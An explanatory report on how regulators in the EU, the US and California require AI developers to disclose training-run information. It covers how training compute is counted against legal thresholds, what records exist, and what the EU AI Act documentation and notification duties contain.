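# Mandated disclosure of AI training-run information to regulators and safety institutes

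## Training runs, the records they leave, and what makes a record auditable

Developers of large AI models keep detailed records of training, and governments have begun to demand some of that information. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document their models and to notify the European Commission about the largest ones. Several US states have passed their own laws. The government safety institutes that test advanced models in the United Kingdom and the United States receive information under agreements with developers.

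Disclosure arrangements differ considerably in what the public body receives. One developer may hand over a log that its machines recorded during training, while another may write a paragraph stating how much computation the training used. An official can compare the log with a cloud company's invoice but has to take the developer's word for the paragraph.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. The parameters start out more or less random. The developer then feeds the model text in the form of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

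A training run is this process repeated on many processors for days or months. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. After this long first stage, called pre-training, the developer trains the model in shorter stages to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error.

The training program condenses the model's errors into one number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data. Lower is better.

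Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. If a developer ran 10,000 of these chips at peak speed for 100 days, they would perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If the run averages 40% of peak speed (its utilisation), the training compute is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

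A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data or training compute. Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, but each further improvement takes more compute than the last. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, plot their losses, and extend the curve to forecast the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

### The records

The records of a training run start with the run plan, which engineers write beforehand to fix the model's size, the number of tokens, the chips and the expected duration. They base the plan on small test runs, which together can cost as much as the run they prepare for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for searches for good training settings and $2 million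 for the final pre-training run. A regulator who asks only about the final run would not learn about the searches.

Software creates several records automatically during a training run. The scheduler, which assigns work to chips, writes a job log of which chips worked on which task, when each task started and stopped, and what failed. The training program records the loss every few steps, and plotting these values gives the loss curve. At intervals it also saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the parameters, so that the run can resume after a fault. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage and developers commonly delete most of them, so a right to inspect checkpoints has little effect unless developers are also required to keep them.

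Money leaves a separate trail. Somebody sold or rented the chips, and somebody supplied the electricity.

| Record | What an outsider could learn from it | Who else may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Run plan | Intended size, data and compute, before training starts | Usually nobody |
| Small test runs | The basis of the developer's forecast for the large run | Usually nobody |
| Job log | How many chips worked, and for how long | The cloud company, if the developer rents its chips |
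| Loss curve | The course of the run, its interruptions and its final loss | Usually nobody |
| Checkpoints | Model size and, with suitable test data, loss | The public, for the final version, if the developer releases it |
| Chip and power bills | A ceiling on the compute the developer could have used | Chip sellers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers |

All of these are primary records because the training process or a transaction produced them at the time. A summary is a statement the developer writes about its records and submits without them. A summary can be honest, and a careful one may be more accurate than a badly kept log, but an outsider cannot confirm either from the summary alone.

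### Why regulators want the information

Legislators have written FLOP into law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it applies stricter duties to such models. Heim and Koessler defend this use of training compute because it rises with a model's capabilities, is easy to calculate, can be estimated before training starts, and can be verified by an outside party such as a cloud company. They concede that it is a crude proxy for danger. Some models trained with high compute raise little concern, some trained with low compute could do serious harm, and better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve closer examination.

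The threshold that triggers the duty is awkward even as a filter, because the developer can calculate whether a training run has reached it, while the regulator can usually only estimate this.

The other reason is forecasting, where the gap between developers and everyone else is wider. A recent disclosure by OpenAI gives an idea of its size. On 22 November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published its internal measurements of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) He proposed the measure as a common way to compare developers and a basis for shared safety standards, and acknowledged that publication gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Two days later the evaluation organisation METR published an analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,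 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) welcomed the release as "great and rare transparency". The release was entirely at OpenAI's discretion. The change of pace dates from February, and the public could read about it in November. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so an outsider cannot repeat the measurement, even with full access to the models, unless the company also shares the test data.

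### Five questions to put to a disclosure

Auditable evidence is information that someone independent of the developer can test against primary records or outside sources. The answers to five questions determine whether a disclosure meets this standard and, if not, how much weight to give it.

1. Is it specific? A figure with a unit and a stated scope can turn out to be wrong. Vague wording seldom can. Some developers say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database, notes, and a wide range of values would fit either phrase.
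2. Is it a primary record or a summary? With a summary, the developer has already decided what to count and what to leave out.
3. Does the regulator receive it, or only have a right to ask? A right to ask works only if an official knows that the record exists, decides to request it, and finds that the developer has kept it.
4. Can the regulator check it against a source the developer does not control? The last column of the table above is the place to start.
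5. Is a false statement punishable? Where checking is difficult, the fear of a penalty may be the main thing that keeps a figure honest.

A disclosure can be strong on one question and weak on another, so it is better to keep the answers separate than to combine them into one score.

The first example is a published statement. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that training its flagship model had taken 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and had emitted between 2 and 300 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Wan and colleagues. The compute figure is specific, but the carbon range is too wide to be very informative, since its top is 150 times its bottom. All three figures are summaries. Regulators could read them without asking, but only because the company chose to publish them, and in 2025 it published none of the three.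 A reader could check whether the compute and electricity figures are plausible together, which would expose a careless error but not two numbers invented to match. Because the disclosure was voluntary, an error would have broken no reporting duty, though general law against misleading customers or investors might have applied.

Suppose a regulator requests and receives the job log of a training run. The log is specific down to the chip and the minute, and it is a primary record if the developer exports it whole. It does worse than the published sentence on the third question, because the regulator receives nothing until an official asks for the right thing. For example, a run spread over two data centres may leave two logs, and the official would have to request both.

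If the developer rented its chips, its training log should match the cloud company's billing records for the same hours. Heim and Koessler count this among the main attractions of compute as a regulatory measure, since a cloud company can confirm usage without revealing how the model works. The check is weaker where the developer owns its data centres, because the nearest outsiders are then the electricity supplier and the chip seller, whose records cover a whole site or a whole order rather than a single run. Whether a developer can be punished for doctoring the log depends on the law under which the official asked for it.

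Even a genuine log does not give the FLOP figure that the law uses. It records chip-hours, and to convert those to FLOP an official needs the utilisation, which the developer measures. Without the utilisation, the official can calculate only the maximum FLOP the run could have used. A regulator is best served by having both the log and the published figure, because the figure commits the developer to a claim that the official can test against the log.

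### What developers publish without a mandate

Developers used to publish more about their models. In the early 2020s, the names of large models often included their parameter counts, as in GPT-3 175B and PaLM 540B. The change is usually dated to March 2023, when OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4 and declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or how it had built the data set, citing competition and safety.

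The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most complete survey of current disclosure practice. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities use it to score developers on 100 items of information. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues examined the flagship models of 13 companies as of May 2025.

| Item | Companies that disclose it, of 13 | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final training run | 2 | IBM, Writer |
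| Size of the training data | 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Basic model properties, including model size | 6 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Who supplied the compute | 9 | All except Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The figure for model size follows from the scores Wan and colleagues give for groups of items. It may be slightly low, because a company earned the point only if it also disclosed several other basic properties. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for information about the model itself.

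Regulators worry more about other developers than about the two in the first row, IBM and Writer. Epoch AI estimates that training at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, costs tens of millions of dollars. IBM spent $2 million on its final pre-training run, and Writer, a US company that sells to businesses, reported about $6 million for compute, so both models almost certainly fall below the threshold. Of the 13 flagship models, then, probably none above the threshold had a developer that published its training compute. Wan and colleagues similarly observe that the models outsiders believe used the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least.

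The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare because the researchers rewrote the test in between. Of the 100 items, 55 were new, only 9 were unchanged, and many of the revised ones were stricter. Participation is a clearer sign, and it fell from 74% of the companies approached to 30%, according to the project's own site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up, as Stanford HAI recounts. The Index awards points for disclosure, whether or not anyone has checked the information.

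Stanford HAI found, using data from February 2026, that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published parameter counts, data sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. These omissions distort statistics on model size. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which probably reflects developers' decisions to stop reporting more than the size of the models they built.

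Outsiders estimate the training compute that developers don't disclose. Epoch AI uses published figures where it can, and otherwise calculates compute from the model's architecture and training data, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. When it lacks the information for either calculation, it can infer compute from the model's performance on standard tests. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

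Epoch AI's estimates have wide margins of error. It labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. For Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, it put compute spending between $5 million and $51 million, with 90% confidence. Such estimates are good enough to show how training compute grows across the industry, but they are much less useful to an official who must decide whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold. A "likely" estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, is compatible with a true figure of 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold.

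## Counting the training compute that must be reported

Whether these laws cover a model depends largely on its developer's calculation of training compute. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the EU's instructions for this calculation. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The US instructions are much shorter. They are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and in a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024).

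### The thresholds

| Training compute above | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | If the model generates text, speech, images or video, the Commission will normally treat it as a general-purpose AI model. The developer must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | The law presumes systemic risk. The developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. |
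| 10^26 operations | US federal proposal | The developer would have notified the Commerce Department every quarter and answered its questions. |
| 10^26 operations | California | The developer must publish a report on the model and report critical safety incidents. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. |

The 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission's eight example models, most with one to four billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23 FLOP.

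The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 figure. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can use other grounds to designate a model that is below the threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the existing figure would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. EU governments also asked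 for an update. The journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, delayed enforcement of some duties and prohibited further practices, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm White & Case. Both EU thresholds and the 2025 guidelines appear unchanged as of early December 2026, but a developer whose model is close to a threshold should check the current text.

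### What to include

Developers count compute differently for the two EU thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, they include only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission asks for a cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Included in the cumulative total? |
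|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
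| Training a parent model whose outputs this model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can add a lot to the compute a developer must report. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Some methods use far more compute to generate data than to learn from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it.

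The Commission's rule for merged models is stricter than the one its advisers proposed. Suppose a developer builds one large model out of ten existing models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the developer must count at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the compute of the largest of the ten. They argued that combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have, but conceded that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

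The exclusion for distillation is broader. It covers the compute used to train the parent model, though probably not the compute the parent uses to generate private training data for the smaller model, since that data is like any other private synthetic data. A model could therefore get much of its ability from a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP and still have a total below 10^25. If the developer never releases the parent, the smaller model's total would not reveal that the parent exists.

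Of everything the Commission leaves out of the compute total, exploratory research matters most for understanding scaling. The Commission excludes it because it improves the model only through what people learn from it. The exclusion covers the small runs that developers use to fit their scaling laws. This is reasonable for measuring the final model, since the small runs don't change its parameters. However, the regulator then receives a single total and none of the points on the scaling curve that the developer used to plan the run.

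A developer has a reason to volunteer this material in one situation, when it argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing 10^25 FLOP. The Commission then expects information about the model's capabilities and accepts forecasts based on scaling analyses.

### Two ways to calculate

**The hardware-based method** starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates C for each period and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, the developer takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

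A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Halving the length of the numbers makes them less precise but typically doubles the operations per second. The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does not reduce a developer's count. The developer must also use the peak speed for the format it trained in.

Utilisation is usually the weakest input. Erben and colleagues put the normal range for language models at 20% to 60%. In one example, the Commission estimates the compute of an image model from 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, assumes 50% utilisation, and arrives at about 10^23 FLOP. At 20% the same chip-hours would give 4.3 × 10^22, below the threshold, and at 60% they would give 1.3 × 10^23, above it.

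**The architecture-based method** starts from the model. The developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the common "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every token, this comes to approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is made up of two parts. To predict a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. To work out how each parameter should change, the training program needs about four more. When a model only generates text, without learning from it, the factor is therefore 2.

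D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats, so it can be far larger than the data set. In another of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The formula needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active parameters. For example, a model might have one trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for any one token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. A parameter count is therefore of little use to an official unless it is clear whether it covers all the parameters or only the active ones.

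### One model, counted both ways

For example, a developer might train a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 40 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

From the architecture:

6 × (120 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

From the hardware, 40 days are 3,456,000 seconds, so:

8,000 × 3,456,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP

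Both figures round to 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how the developer arrived at it.

The agreement may be weaker confirmation than it looks. Developers commonly measure utilisation by dividing the number of tokens processed per second by the number the chips could process at peak speed. They calculate that maximum from the number of operations each token requires, which is 6 · P for a dense model. If this developer obtained its 40% this way, the hardware-based estimate already uses the architecture-based formula, so the two results were almost certain to agree.

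Estimates differ more when their inputs are less closely connected. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that the Commission require both figures and apply the threshold to their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission lets developers choose any method.

The count also includes compute used after pre-training. Suppose the developer has the pre-trained model generate 5 trillion tokens of practice material, keeps the best tenth, and trains the model on it. Generating the material takes 2 × (120 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the 0.5 trillion tokens kept takes another 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the cumulative total to about 1.2 × 10^25. Applying the 6 · P · D formula to the training tokens alone would miss the compute used for generation,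 which is more than three-quarters of the addition.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must document its assumptions and the uncertainty in the estimate. The margin is sensible because the developer has to make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, when it cannot know exactly how long the run will last or how well the chips will perform. However, the margin also makes it harder to tell whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

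| Reported figure (× 10^25 FLOP) | True figures within the margin (× 10^25 FLOP) | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 to 0.91 | Below |
| 0.8 | 0.56 to 1.04 | Uncertain |
| 1.1 | 0.77 to 1.43 | Uncertain |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.95 | Above |

A model with a figure between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. The example model is in this range, and so is a model whose developer reports 0.8 × 10^25 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

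A developer that overestimates its training compute will notify the Commission of a model that didn't require notification, and officials can look into it. But a developer whose estimate comes to 0.8 × 10^25 has no duty to notify, so the AI Office will see the figure only if it asks for it.

The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, so a developer may not subtract 30% from a figure it knows. But before a run, it is hard to tell a cautious estimate from a convenient one. If the developer of the example model had forecast a utilisation of 35%, an ordinary value, instead of 40%, its estimate would have been 0.96 × 10^25. To address this, the Commission says that a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, and notify once it becomes clear that the model will exceed the threshold.

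### How the US rules count

The example model's training compute is far below the US threshold of 10^26 operations. The same 8,000 chips would need about a year to reach it, and 80,000 such chips would need 37 days.

Chips do most of their computation in a combined step called a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The Commerce Department's proposal in the Federal Register would have counted this step as two operations. The EU formulas use the same convention, as their factor of 6 implies. A developer that counted each step as one operation would halve the example model's total to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold.

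The proposal also covered integer operations, whereas the EU's definition covers only floating-point operations. It defined training broadly, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, the threshold applied to a "training run", and the Department did not explain whether a developer should add up several runs on the same model. A company that trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each could have argued that it did not have to report either stage.

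California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer applies to a preceding model. A model released below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore cross it months later, as the developer keeps improving it. The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use that much compute.

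SB 53 has nothing comparable to the EU annex. It contains no formula or margin of error and does not mention synthetic data, distillation or discarded experiments, so two developers could in good faith count the same work differently. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must include the compute the other company used. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

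| | EU, 10^25 threshold | US federal proposal | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Later training by the developer | Added | Counts as training, but unclear whether added | Added |
| Private synthetic data | Added | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Method | Any, with two suggested | Not specified, except that a multiply-accumulate is two operations | Not specified |
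| Margin of error | 30% | None stated | None stated |

### Is training compute the right thing to count?

Critics object that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. A developer can now improve a model's answers by letting it work through a problem at length before it replies. This uses compute each time someone uses the model, but that compute doesn't count as training compute. Two models with the same reported total may therefore perform very differently if one works through problems for longer than the other.

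Reinforcement learning raises a related problem, because a given amount of compute may improve a model's abilities much more at this stage than in pre-training. The EU and California both include reinforcement learning in the total, so a developer that counts properly will not miss it. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on worked examples took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, a leading model of 2024. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, about 20% of the compute went into later training, and reasoning improved out of proportion to the compute used. They caution that this is a single case.

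Developers once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% with extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker concluded from such developments that the relationship between compute and capability is too unpredictable to base a legal threshold on, and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis.

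Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that the link has weakened and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Like Heim and Koessler, they defend the threshold as a first filter, which they think should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study. Small models also seem to lack the breadth of large ones, even when they do well on a particular test. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the Commission can still designate it based on its capabilities or impact.

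This is a good argument for keeping a compute threshold, but it relies heavily on the Commission's power to designate models. The Commission would first have to notice the model, and a low compute total gives it no reason to look. The models most likely to be missed are those that owe their abilities to distillation or to long reasoning at the time of use, and officials would need test results to identify them.

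The argument also doesn't settle where the threshold should be. The compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the number of models above it keeps growing while the AI Office has limited capacity to examine them, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues gave more weight to the office's limited capacity and proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The example model would then have been exempt from the stricter duties unless the Commission designated it.

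## What EU law makes developers write down and send

Under the AI Act, most information about training, which can include the amount of compute used, stays in the developer's files until an official requests it. Developers of systemic-risk models must also send some information to the AI Office without being asked. The public receives a summary of the training data and sometimes a summary of the developer's risk assessment.

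| Where the information goes | Which models | What it covers about training |
|---|---|---|
| Into the developer's files, for officials to request | General-purpose models, except most open ones | Compute, size of the model and its data, duration, energy, short written descriptions |
| To the AI Office, without a request | Systemic-risk models | A compute figure, often before training ends, and a general description of training at release |
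| To the public | All general-purpose models | A summary of the training data |

The AI Act states these duties in general terms. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily. A signatory can use it to show compliance with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

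### The documentation on file

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document a general-purpose model and its training, keep the documentation up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the current wording. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the compute and energy used for training, but it doesn't say how precise the figures must be.

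The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a Model Documentation Form. Signatories must have recorded all the information listed on the form by the time they place a model on the EU market, but they can use their own format. The form also specifies which items may go to the AI Office, to the national authorities that supervise AI products in each member state, and to downstream developers, meaning companies that build products on someone else's model.

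The table shows the main numerical fields, filled in for the example model from the previous section, which its developer trained for 40 days on 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Field | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
| Total parameters | 1.2 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
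| Size of the training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| Duration | 40 days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Chip time | 3 × 10^5 H100-days | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

The developer must give the AI Office the compute, number of parameters and data size to at least two significant figures, and the duration and chip time to at least one. It must also describe how it measured or estimated the compute and energy used.

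National authorities see only the order of magnitude of the compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have the same entry as the example model. A model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP might too, depending on how the developer rounds, so a national authority could not tell from this field whether a model is above the EU threshold. This is less of a problem because the AI Office supervises the models themselves. National authorities mostly need the documentation when they examine a high-risk product built on another company's model, and they have to ask the AI Office to request it for them.

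Downstream developers aren't given a compute figure, although they need one to apply the one-third rule for modified models. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the European Commission tells them to use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, this fallback is a tenth of the figure the ordinary rule would give. Downstream developers can request further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the signatory normally has 14 days to provide it.

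The rest of the form consists mostly of short descriptions. Oliver and Bommasani recommend 20 words on the model's architecture, 100 on its design, 400 on the stages of training and 200 on the reasons for the main training decisions. Twenty words is enough to name the type of architecture but little else. A scaling law is most likely to appear in the 200-word explanation, where a developer might say that it chose the model's size based on small test runs. The developer could also give a different reason, or mention the test runs without their results.

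### What an official could do with the form

The numerical fields overlap, so an official can check whether they are consistent. For the example model, the parameter and token entries give the reported compute through the formula 6 · P · D. The chip time gives a rougher check. An entry of 3 × 10^5 H100-days could stand for anything from 250,000 to 350,000, so the utilisation could be anywhere between about 37% and 51%, and every value in that range is plausible. Reporting a second significant figure for chip time would have taken the developer no extra effort and narrowed the range to about 39% to 41%.

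The check is harder for other models. The form has a field for total parameters but none for active parameters, which determine the compute of a mixture-of-experts model. For the trillion-parameter example in the previous section, an official who used the total would calculate twenty times the compute the developer had correctly reported. The developer might explain the difference in its description of the design or of the method of calculation. Repeated data causes a similar problem, because the form has a field for the size of the data set, but the number of passes through it would appear only in the written account of training.

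Reported energy use can be a useful independent check on reported compute if it is measured separately, as an electricity supplier does. However, a developer that doesn't know its energy use can estimate it from the computational resources it used, and that estimate adds nothing to the compute figure. If a cloud company or chip supplier withholds the information needed even for an estimate, the developer can enter "N/A" and state what is missing. The European Commission says that the AI Office will then make its own estimate, also from the computational resources.

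The form has no field for loss, utilisation, small test runs or the split of compute between pre-training and later stages, and developers do not have to attach job logs or loss curves. The AI Office therefore receives only summary figures, though these are specific enough to be proved wrong and are more than most developers publish.

### Ten years of documentation

Signatories keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release on the EU market. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy for the same period. Each version of the form has a number and a date, so an official could request several versions and see whether the compute figure had changed.

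The ten-year retention period covers the documentation but not the records behind it. Signatories to Oliver and Bommasani's code of practice commit to controlling the quality of the documented information and protecting it from unintended changes, but not to keeping the job logs. A developer could therefore keep its compute figure for ten years and delete the log it came from within a month.

For systemic-risk models, the Code's other main chapter adds to the file. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories, under Measure 10.1, to keeping a detailed description of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, its safety measures, and how it fits into AI systems. Signatories must also keep these records for at least ten years. A detailed description of the architecture is a considerable improvement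 on a 20-word one, and a good one would include the number of active parameters. The additions do not cover the training run itself.

Signatories must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk management, but they don't have to compile this material until the AI Office asks for it. An official should check when the developer wrote each part, because an explanation written two years after a decision is weaker evidence than the minutes of the meeting where it was made.

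The AI Office can request only the items on a developer's form that are strictly necessary for its tasks at that moment, and each request has to state its legal basis and purpose. An official investigating one model should be able to justify a request for its compute figure, but one who wanted that figure from 20 developers to study how fast compute is growing would first have to find a task under the Act that made all 20 necessary.

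### The notification

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. In practice the condition is usually the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The notification must show that the model meets the condition, which for compute means giving the two-digit figure and explaining how it was calculated.

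The European Commission expects developers to estimate compute before a large pre-training run, so a notification can arrive before training has finished or even started. The compute figure is the only one about training that the AI Office is certain to receive early, and it may be only a forecast. Article 52 does not mention a second notification with the final figure, so an official who wants to compare the forecast with the final figure may have to request the completed documentation.

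With its notification, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Safety measures generally don't count as such an argument, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents. The stricter duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model after learning of it. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A reader of the list could infer that a model probably passed the compute threshold, but not by how much.

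One notification may cover many products, because the European Commission treats all versions that the same developer derives from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the developer sells them under different names. This suits developers that release frequent updates, but outsiders cannot match notifications to product names with confidence. The Commission acknowledges that deciding whether a release is a new model may require unpublished details of its training.

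Developers send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to send their reports on risk and serious incidents.

### The Framework and the Model Report

A signatory with a systemic-risk model also sends two longer documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages risk across its models. The Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones.

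Suppose the developer of the example model begins its 40-day run on 1 March, knowing that the model will pass the threshold, and releases the model on 1 September.

| Latest date | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The notification, with an estimated compute figure |
| 12 April | Nothing yet, but the developer must have approved its Framework, and it has five business days to give the AI Office access |
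| 1 September | The Model Report |
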